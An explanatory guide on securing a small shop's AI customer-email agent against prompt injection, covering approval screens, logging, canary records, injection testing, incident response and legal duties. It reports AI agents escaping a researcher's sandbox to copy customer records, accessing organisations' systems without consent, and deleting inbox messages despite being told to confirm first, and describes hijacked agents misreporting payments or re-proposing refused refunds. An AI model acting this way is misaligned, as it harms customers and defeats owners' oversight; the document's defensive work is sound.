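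| Proposed action | Likely cost if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Leaves the business? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an email | A late answer | Yes | No | Runs |
| Answer a delivery question | A confused customer | A second email can correct it | Yes | Runs |
| Refund up to $100 | Up to $100 | Only if the customer pays it back | Yes | Runs within the automatic limits |
| Refund above $100 | The price of a sofa | Only if the customer pays it back | Yes | Waits |
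| Change the address on a $900 order | The sofa | Until dispatch | Yes | Waits |
| Delete a customer record | Lost history and guarantees | Only from a backup | No | Never runs |

Reversibility alone would be a poor test of which actions need approval at this shop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through the company's public interface are irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as its example. But nearly half of all actions in that estimate come from software engineering, while a customer-service agent sends an email at the end of nearly every task. Holding every irreversible action for approval would therefore bring back the hundred minutes. The shop can send ordinary replies without approval because other measures already restrict who receives them and whose data they can contain.

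The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, an attacker can avoid approval for a $900 refund by sending an email with injected instructions that lead the agent to treat the refund as routine. The software that carries out the action has to hold it for approval, because a prompt telling the agent to ask first has the same weakness. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent then began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

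The shop's agent may add a hold when a request is unclear, as long as it can't remove one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### A good approval screen

The screen for the $180 refund might look like this.

```
REFUND $180.00 to the original card, ending 4417

Order 48213     1 side table, paid $180.00, delivered 3 June
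Customer        Address verified; no earlier refunds
Shop rule       Refunds above $100 need an employee
Effect          Full refund; the customer keeps the table
Claim           "Cracked leg" (customer's words)   [Open email and photo]

[Refuse]   [Refund $180.00]
Expires at 17:00 tomorrow. No answer means no refund.
```

The program takes the recipient, amount and order details from the order and payment systems. The screen leaves out the agent's own summary, because a hijacked agent could describe a $900 payment as a small correction. It labels the customer's claim as the customer's, so that the employee doesn't mistake it for something the shop has confirmed. The line about the effect states the combined result of the action and lets the reviewer open the evidence behind it, as Hossain and colleagues advise. The screen should also show when a fact is missing.

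Each approval should cover a single action and be valid only once. The program stores the order number, amount and card that the employee approved, and issues the refund with exactly those details. If the agent changes the amount afterwards, it needs a new approval. The program should also repeat its fixed checks just before it issues the refund, because a colleague may have refunded the same order in the meantime. The employee approves the refund in a system that the agent can't log in to, because an agent that can operate the screen could press the approval button itself.

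If nobody answers the approval request, the refund doesn't happen. A request that expires on a Friday evening shouldn't be lost, so the program puts it back on Monday's list and tells the customer that an employee will look at it.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may respond to a refused $180 refund by proposing $170, then $160, until an employee approves one. The shop's program can prevent this by blocking further refund proposals for an order after a refusal, unless the employee asks for a different amount.

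### Delay, undo and sampling

The main objection to approval is that it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. Hospitals have had this problem with AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages got no response, so staff had more to review. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can mean more editing for doctors. A question about a sofa's delivery date is easier to answer than a medical one, but a shop that requires approval for everything could still lose much of the time its agent saves.

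Anthropic responded to the problem by having Claude Code ask users for approval less often. In August 2026 it made an automated check the default for most subscribers. The check blocks risky actions and asks the user when the agent can't find a safer route. This weakens the argument of Wang and colleagues, who pointed out in the spring that none of the products they studied let a model alone judge whether an action was safe. But they also argue that a model often lacks information only the user has, and this applies to the shop. A model can recognise a dangerous command from its text, but whether to give a loyal customer $180 depends on what the owner wants. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

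For actions the shop can reverse, it can use an undo period, a fixed time in which a person can cancel the action. Yan suggests a short countdown before the action runs, or a chance to undo it afterwards. Unlike an action that needs approval, the action goes ahead if nobody objects, so an undo period suits a $40 refund but not a $900 one.

A delay can also make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. The program could hold each reply in an outbox for 20 minutes and pay the day's small refunds together at 4 p.m. An employee who notices something odd can then cancel a payment instead of asking a customer to return it. The delay should count only working hours. Employees also need a prompt to check, such as a message at 3:30 p.m. with the number of refunds and their total, because without a check the delay only makes customers wait.

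Some evidence suggests that users move on their own from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. That suggests experienced users are still watching, though it doesn't show that they catch more harm than they would by approving each step.

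Sampling suits the replies. An employee can read a random ten of the 200 sent each day in five minutes, at 30 seconds each. If the agent gets two replies a day wrong because its instructions contain an old returns policy, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 10% on any day and about 90% over 22 days. Sampling will therefore probably uncover a recurring fault within a month, assuming the employee recognises the error. It would miss a single malicious reply 95% of the time, and the customer would already have received the reply by the time the employee read it.

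## Continuous governance

Continuous governance is the recurring work of keeping the earlier measures up to date. It differs from a written AI policy, which states what a firm intends, and from an audit, which checks the set-up on a single day. For example, an employee who reads ten of the agent's replies a day may discover that its instructions contain an old returns policy. Someone then has to correct the instructions, test the agent again and make sure the next policy change reaches it.

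CERT-In (2026), India's national computer emergency response team, warns that organisations can no longer rely only on periodic assessments, because attackers need less and less time to exploit a weakness. A firm of 15 people can't watch its systems around the clock, but it can test its agent after every change and use a few automatic alerts to catch problems between tests.

### How a safe set-up decays

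Suppose the furniture shop tests its agent in January and every measure works. By December, ordinary business may have undone several of them. (All figures about the shop in this section are illustrative.)

When an employee connects a note-taking app to the support mailbox, the app's maker can read customers' emails, and so can anyone who breaks into the maker's systems. According to The Hacker News, a breach at the web company Vercel began this way, with the compromise of Context.ai, a tool that a Vercel employee used.

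A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the settings page. The agent may then react differently to the same email, and a safeguard such as marking outside text may no longer help.

In September, the employee who set up the courier connector leaves, but the connector still runs under her login. Closing her account would stop the agent from tracking parcels, so a colleague keeps it open. In November, when the shop is busy, someone gives the agent access to all past orders so that it can answer questions about guarantees. They plan to remove the access in January but forget.

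Forgotten access can cause harm long after it is needed. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes a break-in at Klue, which makes market intelligence software. On 11 June 2026, attackers got in with a long-dormant credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They changed Klue's software to collect the tokens its customers used to connect other systems, then used those tokens to copy sales data from customers, including the security company Huntress.

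Leaked credentials that still work are common. The security company GitGuardian searches public code for leaked passwords and keys. About 64% of the valid ones it found in 2022 still worked four years later, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

### A one-page agent register

An agent register lists every agent a firm runs, with the facts someone needs to check or stop it. The shop's register needs one page per agent. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, notes that CERT-In recommends an inventory of AI systems and their integrations.

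| Entry | The shop's customer-email agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ruth Keller, operations manager. Deputy: Sam Odell, accounts. Both mobile numbers |
| Purpose | Answers questions about orders and proposes refunds, address changes and cancellations. No marketing or supplier mail |
| Data | Support mailbox, the sender's own recent orders, parcel tracking, returns policy |
| Tools | Look up the sender's order, write a reply to the sender, propose a refund or change |
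| Credentials | Own mail login, read-only order key, read-only payment key. The refund program has a separate key. All issued 12 January 2026, renewed every six months |
| Last test | 3 November 2026, after the vendor changed the model. It followed none of 20 planted instructions |
| How to stop it | Switch off the "support" workflow, then revoke each key on the mail, order and payment providers' pages (links). Sam needed six minutes in the last drill |

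The agent owner is the named person responsible for the agent's access, behaviour and shutdown. In a small firm this may be the business owner, but it can't be the vendor, who doesn't know what the firm wants its agent to do. It can't be "the support team" either, because on a Saturday each member may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The agent owner's deputy needs the same logins and should run the shutdown drill at least once.

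The register names the credentials but never contains them, so anyone who steals it can't use it to gain access. A printed copy helps if an attacker locks the staff out of their accounts.

The register also has to include tools that people don't think of as agents, such as a new AI feature in the accounting software. The agent owner can find most of them by checking the firm's card statements and the lists of connected apps in the mail, order and payment systems. If a connected app isn't in the register and nobody can explain its purpose, the agent owner removes it. This check takes perhaps half an hour a month. The firm should also do it whenever an employee leaves.

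### Intrusions that the victims missed

WorkOS provides developer software to at least 3,000 companies. In October 2026, an AI agent got into an internal application that WorkOS's sales teams used. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) relays the company's account.

This agent came from outside WorkOS. A security researcher had been testing it with ARTEX, a framework for automated break-in tests, and told WorkOS that the agent had escaped from its test environment. The agent first entered the application on 25 October and copied customer records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed an unusually high number of queries to the customer database later that day, after the copying had ended.

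WorkOS named four gaps. Anyone on the internet could reach the application, and it accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers. Nothing limited how fast a user could retrieve records, and WorkOS's monitoring did not detect the intruder for five days. An alert on the number of queries might have interrupted the copying on 30 October, but it probably would not have prevented the first access on 25 October.

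On 15 October 2026, CERT-In published an advisory about outside AI models and agents that had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations during their developers' research and evaluation work. *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* (Aryan) reports that they read business records, including personal data, using credentials the organisations had left in public code and configuration files. The organisations did not notice the access. The AI developers found it in their own reviews and told CERT-In. An official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which responded to the newspaper.

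Neither case shows a firm's own customer-service agent going wrong, so they are little evidence of how often that happens. The Indian cases can't be used to estimate a general detection rate either, because CERT-In learned of them only through the developers' disclosures. But the cases do bear on what the shop has to monitor, because anyone who finds the agent's order key can use it directly, and nothing unusual will appear in the agent's own log. WorkOS discovered its intruder through the customer database, and a shop should look there too.

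### What to log

For each email, the shop's program should record:

- the time, the message's ID and the customer it verified;
- every tool call, with the values the model supplied and the number of records that came back;
- which fixed rule allowed, held or refused each action, and which employee approved it;
- the version of the model and the credential it used.

The business should also record every change to the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and who made it. Without this record, an employee who notices the agent behaving differently can't tell whether someone recently edited its instructions.

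The log doesn't need the text of the emails, because the message ID is enough to find the original. Leaving the text out also limits what a stolen log reveals. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log, because an attacker who hijacked the agent would have good reason to tamper with it. Keeping the log for a year is sensible, since stolen keys can stay in use for months and the entries take up little space.

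The order system, mail provider and payment provider keep their own logs, which show who used each key and from where. Some products offer these logs only on more expensive plans or delete them after a few weeks, so the agent owner should check this before an emergency.

### Five alerts for a firm without security staff

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. If each of five alerts goes off by mistake once a month, the agent owner gets about one false alarm a week. With 40 such alerts, the owner would get about two every working day, and people would soon dismiss them the way they dismiss approval requests.

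| Alert | The shop's threshold | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups | More than 250 a day with the order key, about twice the usual number | Pause the agent and block the key |
| Invented customers | Any lookup of one of 20 customers who don't exist | Pause the agent and block the key |
| Refunds | The daily limit of $500, or three refusals in a day because the order belongs to someone else | Pause refunds and read the emails |
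| Access | A new connected app, key, administrator or mail-forwarding rule | Find out who added it, or remove it |
| Silence | No log entries for two working hours | Check that the agent and its log are running |

The agent owner can set the thresholds by looking at a few ordinary weeks and raise them temporarily before a sale. The first two alerts should trigger an automatic response, because there may be nobody checking a phone on Saturday night. A false alarm would then delay some of the shop's replies. According to The Indian Express, CERT-In similarly advises AI developers that an agent should stop automatically if it reaches unauthorised systems or credentials, and that an independent person should be able to end the process.

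A patient thief can stay under the first threshold. If the agent makes 130 lookups a day and a thief with its key adds 100, the total of 230 triggers no alert. The invented customers can expose this kind of theft. A thief who opens 100 of the 40,000 records a day at random has about a 50% chance of hitting at least one of the 20 invented ones within two weeks (1 − (1 − 20/40,000)^1,400). False alarms are unlikely because no employee or genuine customer has a reason to open these records.

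If an order system can't raise an alert about a particular record, the shop can give each invented customer a working email address that it uses nowhere else. Mail from a stranger to one of these addresses shows that somebody has copied the list, though only after they have begun to use it.

Fake credentials work on the same principle. An employee can leave a worthless key in the shared drive and treat any attempt to use it as a break-in. Free services create such keys in a few minutes.

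### Planted instructions after every change

Alerts detect harm that has already begun, so an employee should also test the agent after any change to its model, connectors, prompts, form fields or permissions. To check whether the change has made the agent more vulnerable, the employee can expand the two-email test for workflow tools into a longer series of harmless prompt injections.

1. The employee writes from a private address to the shop's real support address. A vendor's test window won't do, because it may bypass the mail filter, the identity check or the workflow that customers' messages pass through.
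2. Each email contains an ordinary question and a planted instruction. Some instructions ask for a change in the reply, such as an odd word. Others ask for a tool, for example to look up the order of an invented customer.
3. The employee varies the wording and the place. Some instructions go into an attachment, a forwarded message or the gift message of a test order.
4. The employee checks the sent mail and the logs. The agent's own statement that it ignored the instruction is no evidence.
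5. A few emails contain no planted instruction, because an agent that has stopped working altogether would also pass.
6. The result goes into the register with the date and the reason for the test.

The log should distinguish two kinds of failure. If the model tries to open the invented customer's order and the lookup tool refuses, the model has failed but the fixed rule has worked, which the shop can accept. If the order's details appear in the reply, the agent owner switches the agent off until someone finds the cause. An attempt to open an invented customer's record should also trigger the second alert, so the exercise tests that alert too.

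### What 20 clean trials prove

An agent that follows one planted instruction in ten has a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials (0.9²⁰, using the formula for repeated attacks), so passing doesn't rule out a serious weakness.

To find the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with n clean trials at 95% confidence, one looks for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

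(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

At 30 seconds each, an employee can check 20 trials in about ten minutes and 300 in two and a half hours. The shorter test is enough to find a gross fault, such as a workflow that now passes the email's text to a model with tools. The shop can also combine its results over time. At 20 trials a month, it reaches 300 after 15 months if it changes nothing, but it has to restart the count when the model changes.

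A fixed rule needs far fewer trials than the model does. Running the refund program's list of forbidden proposals once after each change provides more evidence than sending the model 300 emails could. A small firm that relies mainly on fixed limits can therefore accept the weak evidence about the model that 20 trials provide.

The calculation is valid only if the planted instructions resemble real attacks. A test that plants twenty copies of one sentence mostly shows how the agent handles that sentence, and no test of this kind covers an attacker who adapts to the agent's defenses.

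Repeating a failed test until it passes also makes the result unreliable. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% per trial has a 36% chance of passing a 20-trial test, but a 74% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After a failure, the agent owner should change something before retesting and keep the failed result in the register.

### An incident hour by hour

Suppose at 10:00 on a Saturday, Sam gets a phone alert that someone has used the agent's order key to open a fake customer's record.

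At 10:00, Sam confirms that the alert has already paused the agent and blocked the key. He lets new emails collect in the ordinary inbox and writes down the time, because legal deadlines may start from then.

At 10:15, Sam revokes everything in the register's credentials row, including the refund program's key, because pausing the agent doesn't stop a thief who has copied its other credentials. He also looks for new administrators and mail-forwarding rules. He leaves the agent's account in place, since deleting it might delete its history. CERT-In found that in criminal campaigns against Indian firms, attackers returned on a larger scale to victims that had only partly closed the gaps.

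At 11:00, Ruth downloads the logs from the agent, the order system, the mail provider and the payment provider before any of them expire. Investigators at WorkOS could confirm the researcher's account because they had their own logs to compare it with.

At 12:00, Ruth begins restoring the data. The order system shows that the intruder also changed 14 delivery addresses. She restores only those 14 from Friday night's backup, because restoring the whole database would erase Saturday's orders. If a changed order has already left the warehouse, she calls the courier first. The staff have practised this because they heard about PocketOS, whose most recent usable backup was three months old.

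At 14:00, Ruth looks for the affected customers. The log shows that the key has been used to open 312 customers' records since Thursday evening. For 130 of them, the agent was answering the customer's email at the time. The other 182 customers had not written to the shop, so Ruth treats their data as stolen. If the log held only daily totals, she would have to assume that the thief might have seen any of the 40,000 customers' records.

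At 16:00, Ruth calls the insurer's emergency number before hiring an investigator, because some policies pay only for firms the insurer has approved. She also tells the agent's vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem.

Between Sunday and Tuesday, Ruth reports the breach to the authorities where the law requires it and writes to the 182 customers. She should tell them what the thief saw, what the shop has done and which tricks to expect, such as a false delivery fee for a sofa they ordered. Klue's first alert, on 13 June, didn't indicate which customers the theft affected. Three days later, some Huntress employees received an extortion email.

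The agent goes back into use only after Ruth has found out how the thief got the key, issued new keys and rerun the planted-instruction test.

### Duties under data protection law

A firm that offers goods to people in the EU or the UK must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its UK version, even if it has no office there. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk and, where appropriate, a process for testing it regularly. The register and the test results are good evidence of that process. Article 28 requires a written contract with any vendor that handles personal data on the firm's behalf.

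The regulation's definition of a breach covers loss, alteration and destruction of personal data as well as theft. An agent can therefore cause a breach without any intruder, for example by deleting 600 customer records while tidying up or by sending one customer's address to another.

Under Article 33, the firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, including weekends, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The shop's deadline, measured from the first alert, is 10:00 on Tuesday. The firm can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. Under Article 34, it must also tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high. It must record every breach, including those it needn't report. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the EU deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for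 high-risk breaches, so the agent owner should check the rule on the authority's website when filling in the register. In the UK, firms must also offer a way to complain about their handling of personal data and acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

The United States has no general federal law on notifying customers of a data breach, but every state has its own, and the one that applies is usually that of the state where the customer lives. California and New York both require notice within 30 days of discovery, and Texas within 60. Most state laws apply only if a thief gets a name together with something more sensitive, such as a social security number, a driver's licence number or a card number with its security code. They usually don't cover names, addresses and furniture orders alone. But a customer may have emailed a photo of a bank card, so Ruth has to search the messages the thief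 could read before she decides whether to notify customers.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, in July 2026. It postponed some of the Act's duties, but several already apply to a small shop with EU customers.

Since 2 August 2026, the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people has had to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers include any organisation that has developed a chatbot under its own brand. If the shop builds an agent that answers customers in the shop's name, each reply should therefore state that an AI system wrote it. If an employee reads and sends every draft, the customer is arguably dealing with a person, but a line at the bottom disclosing the use of AI is easy to add.

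Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The transitional period for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Small firms mostly depend on their model's developer for this marking and should ask what it offers.

Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine for breaking these transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium firms, Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

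Firms that use AI must also take "measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes the amended duty on its page *AI literacy*. Ruth could reasonably start by spending an hour showing her colleagues the register, the approval screen and a few planted emails.

The stricter rules for high-risk systems will apply to most stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027. Answering delivery questions isn't a high-risk use, but CV-sorting software and credit scoring are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. If the shop has its agent sort the job applications that arrive in the same inbox, or lets it decide who may pay for a sofa in instalments, the shop may take on duties that didn't apply when the agent only handled customer service. Such a change should show up in the purpose row of the register.

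### Where customers' emails go after the agent reads them

A vendor's product may send each email to a model run by another company. To find out what happens to such text, HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million test requests to AI services between July and November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that each request contained a web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty cloud account, none of which existed anywhere else. If anyone used one of them, Moore could tell which request had leaked and which route it had taken.

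At least three companies that host models had leaked data to attackers. In late October, attackers stole about 200 of the bait keys, and the hosts did not know until Dragos told them. Attackers tried some keys within hours and used them for tens of thousands of commands. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* points out that the hosts processed the bait alongside real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

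Other leaks needed no break-in. Some resellers could read and keep the requests that passed through them. One Chinese laboratory's systems later visited secret web addresses contained in requests to its models. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that this happened with more than half of those requests, and with about two thirds of the ones marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention". According to Moore, a privacy flag binds only the first service that receives the request.

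Many of the test requests went through OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many hosts. OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 connections, some only as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified them.

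Together AI, Phala and Novita have all publicly disclosed incidents, each with a different cause. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of customers' requests. An attacker broke into one of Phala's servers. A faulty setting at Novita sent some requests to another company for more than five months.

Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* stresses that the study doesn't show that all AI providers leak. An untriggered canary also doesn't prove that nobody read the request, since a thief may ignore the bait. The results raise the most concern about cheap routes with several intermediaries. A small firm may be using such a route without knowing it, because its software vendor chose the host.

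Four questions cover most of what a buyer needs to know.

| Question to the vendor | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do you or your subcontractors train models on our customers' emails? | No, and the contract rules it out for both | A setting that the customer has to find |
| How long do you keep emails, replies and logs? | A number of days for each, including backups | "As long as necessary" |
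| Which companies receive our data, including the one that runs the model? | A list of names, with notice before it changes | "Trusted partners" |
| How soon will you tell us about a breach? | Within 24 or 48 hours, with a list of our affected customers | Only "without undue delay" |

The last phrase comes from the GDPR, which sets no deadline in hours for vendors. The third question matters even with a large, well-known vendor. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. OpenAI said in its notice that the theft exposed no chats, passwords or payment details, but affected some users who had submitted help requests.

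The shop can also repeat Moore's test on a small scale by putting a fake key in a test customer's email. A secret link is less reliable for this because many mail filters open links to check them. A filter that removes passwords and keys before text leaves the shop also helps, but it won't detect a customer's address or a remark about an operation.

### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance can pay for investigators, lawyers and letters to customers, but it may not cover harm caused by an agent. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Those policies cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. Breach costs usually fall under a separate cyber policy, which an owner would need to check separately.

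Refund fraud is harder to insure against because cover for payments made under false pretences often requires that somebody deceived an employee. If the agent issues a refund because of instructions injected into an email, the insurer may argue that no employee was involved. Before buying a policy, the owner should ask the insurer for a written answer on whether it covers this example, and whether it covers the agent's mistakes when there is no attacker.

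Insurers commonly ask applicants whether they use multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password), have tested backups, and check changes to bank details. The business has to keep its answers true. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the firm used multi-factor login less widely than its application had stated, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

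## Which measures to adopt first

The furniture shop would need about 43 hours to put all these safeguards in place, and its agent would keep reading 200 emails a day in the meantime. The owner therefore needs an order that removes most of the danger in the first few hours. (All figures about the shop in this section are illustrative, including the hours.)

### Ordinary security comes before any of it

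A firm should have multifactor login, software updates and a tested backup in place before it connects an agent. Limits on the agent offer little protection if an attacker can log in as the owner and remove them.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's guidance on agents is based on a "Core Four": strong logins, software updates, resistance to phishing, and secure sharing and storage. In November 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a guide for businesses with no employees besides their owners. The guide recommends multifactor login on every account that offers it and backups that the owner has tested, according to Help Net Security's *NIST publishes cybersecurity guide for businesses too small to have IT staff* (2026).

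The same month, the UK's NCSC issued guidance in response to the spread of automated attack tools such as ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these tools mostly exploit simple weaknesses, such as default or leaked credentials. The NCSC expects AI-driven defences to be the best answer eventually, but for now it wants organisations to put basic controls first.

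The shop should start with the mail account, because anyone who controls it can reset most other passwords. Helping 15 people with their logins for ten minutes each takes two and a half hours. Updates and a trial restore of the order database bring the total to about six hours.

### Four criteria

A measure is worth adopting early if it greatly limits the damage an attack can do, takes little time and money, works even when the model is fooled, and loses effectiveness slowly. The third criterion follows from the advice to assume that some injections will succeed. Sophos, which sells security products, gives the same advice in *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

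| Measure | Effect on the blast radius | Set-up at the shop | Works if the model is fooled? | What wears it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only, refunds off, spare access removed | Very large | 1.5 hours | Yes | Each new connection |
| A named owner and a practised shutdown | Shortens the harm | 1 hour | Yes | Staff changes |
| Separate accounts and narrow keys | Large | 3 hours | Yes | "Temporary" extra access |
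| One customer's records per email | From 40,000 records to one | 4 hours | Yes | Changes to the workflow |
| Replies only to that customer, no keys in shared files | Large | 3 hours | Yes | New files and tools |
| Refund check with a daily cap | From the account balance to $500 a day | 8 hours | Yes | Changes in policy or prices |
| Approval of large actions | Moderate | 2 hours, then 5 minutes a day | If the employee notices | Fatigue, within a single session |
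| Reader without tools | Moderate once the other limits exist | 6 hours | Yes | One careless edit |
| Register, tests and alerts | Shortens the harm | 6 hours, then 2.5 a month | Alerts do | Every change of model |
| Injection filter | None, but fewer hijacks | Minutes, if built in | No | Attackers who adapt |

Approval ranks below the fixed rules because people approve many requests they should refuse, and because it takes time every day. It would rank higher on effect alone.

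### The two official lists

The Cyber Readiness Institute's guide of March 2026 has ten steps for small firms. The NCSC's post *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* followed on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the post as interim advice that formal guidance will replace. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still described it as interim in November.

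The intended readers differ. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* says the NCSC mainly addresses organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. The accountants' institute ICAEW points out in its *Cyber roundup* (2026) that these include small and medium organisations.

| Measure | Cyber Readiness Institute | NCSC | Can a firm without technical staff do it? |
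|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how much autonomy the agent needs | Not a step | The starting point | Yes |
| Own identity, narrow permissions, short-lived keys | Steps 1 and 3 | Yes | Mostly, if the product has the settings |
| Input and output filters | Step 4 | An extra safeguard for high-risk uses | Only if the product includes them |
| Monitoring | Step 7, in real time | In real time and afterwards | Simple alerts only |
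| Human approval | Step 8 | For higher-risk uses | Yes |
| Sandbox, with network access denied by default | Not a step | Central | No |
| Immediate shutdown | Not a step | Yes | Yes, with practice |

Both lists include giving each agent its own identity, restricting what it can reach and keeping people in charge of risky actions. Neither ranks its measures by effect or cost. The Institute numbers its steps without explaining the order, but it describes the "best defense" as least privilege plus human approval for high-stakes actions such as payments. The NCSC starts with autonomy because the other controls depend on it, but it doesn't say which measures a firm with limited time should adopt first.

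The Institute's step 8 lists emails to customers among the high-risk actions that need approval. If the shop followed this literally, an employee would have to spend about five hours a day checking replies, which is reasonable for the first week but not for the whole first year.

The main measure a small firm can't build is a sandbox, a closed-off environment that controls what the agent can reach. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Andrew Bolster of the software security company Black Duck says that maintaining a secure boundary is much harder than setting an agent to work inside one. The NCSC also advises using tamper-proof logs, and proxies that add credentials to a request so that the agent never sees them. These need specialist staff too.

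Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, suggests that a firm buying its agent can turn such items into questions for the vendor. The most useful question is which of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction the agent runs at. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the model's own service. At level 4 it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox. The shop's agent needs the mail, order and payment systems, so level 2 is the realistic target. Heaton's other questions are whose identity the agent uses, what it logs, whether the customer can see the log, and how to turn the agent off.

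Organisations can follow one of the NCSC's suggestions at no cost by running an agent only during office hours at first, when someone is there to watch it. They can extend its hours to nights and weekends once they have seen that the controls work.

### Halving the success rate or limiting the loss

A rough calculation shows why limits on access come before better detection.

expected yearly loss = attempts × success rate × reachable loss

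Suppose the full refund agent faces 100 injection attempts a year and 0.1% of them succeed. A hijacker can reach 40,000 customer records, which would cost the shop $5 each if they leaked, and a payment account holding $50,000. The reachable loss is $250,000, so the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 × $250,000 = $25,000 a year.

Entrepreneur UK's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* cites an estimate that the average significant cyber attack on a UK organisation costs £195,000. This suggests $250,000 is a plausible cost for a bad incident, although the estimate isn't specific to agents or firms of 15.

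A better filter might halve the success rate. The shop could also limit the agent to the sender's own record, or cap refunds at $500 a day. With that cap, a hijack that goes unnoticed over a long weekend could lose the shop $2,000. The table gives the rounded expected yearly loss in each case.

| Inputs | No new measure | Success rate halved | One record | Refund cap | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
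| As above | $25,000 | $12,500 | $5,000 | $20,200 | $200 |
| 1,000 attempts | $250,000 | $125,000 | $50,000 | $202,000 | $2,000 |
| A leaked record costs $0.50 | $7,000 | $3,500 | $5,000 | $2,200 | $200 |
| One-record limit already in place, $3,000 in the account | $300 | $150 | $300 | $200 | $200 |

Neither the number of attempts nor the original success rate affects the ranking, because both multiply every column equally. A limit beats halving the success rate whenever it removes more than half of the reachable loss. With the starting inputs, the one-record limit does this easily, but the refund cap alone doesn't, because the customer list accounts for most of the reachable loss.

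The ranking changes with the value of what the agent can reach. If a leaked record costs less than about $1.20, the refund cap saves more than the one-record limit. In the last row, halving the success rate saves more than the refund cap because little is left to protect. But only about $50 a year is at stake there, so the owner can choose whichever measure is less trouble.

A filter would have to stop more than 99% of the attacks that now succeed to reduce the shop's expected loss as much as the two limits do together. Anthropic's filters stopped a little over three quarters in its coding tests. At that rate, a filter would reduce the expected loss to about $5,500, roughly the same as the one-record limit alone.

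A one-record limit would make some agents useless, such as one that compares all 40,000 customers for a sales report. The owner of such an agent has to remove one of the other two parts of the lethal trifecta instead.

The formula overstates the loss when many attacks succeed, since a second theft of the same customer list does less damage than the first. It also treats a 10% chance of losing $250,000 as equal to a certain loss of $25,000, although only the larger loss could close the shop. The risk of closure is another reason to limit the worst case first.

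### The first day, week, month and quarter

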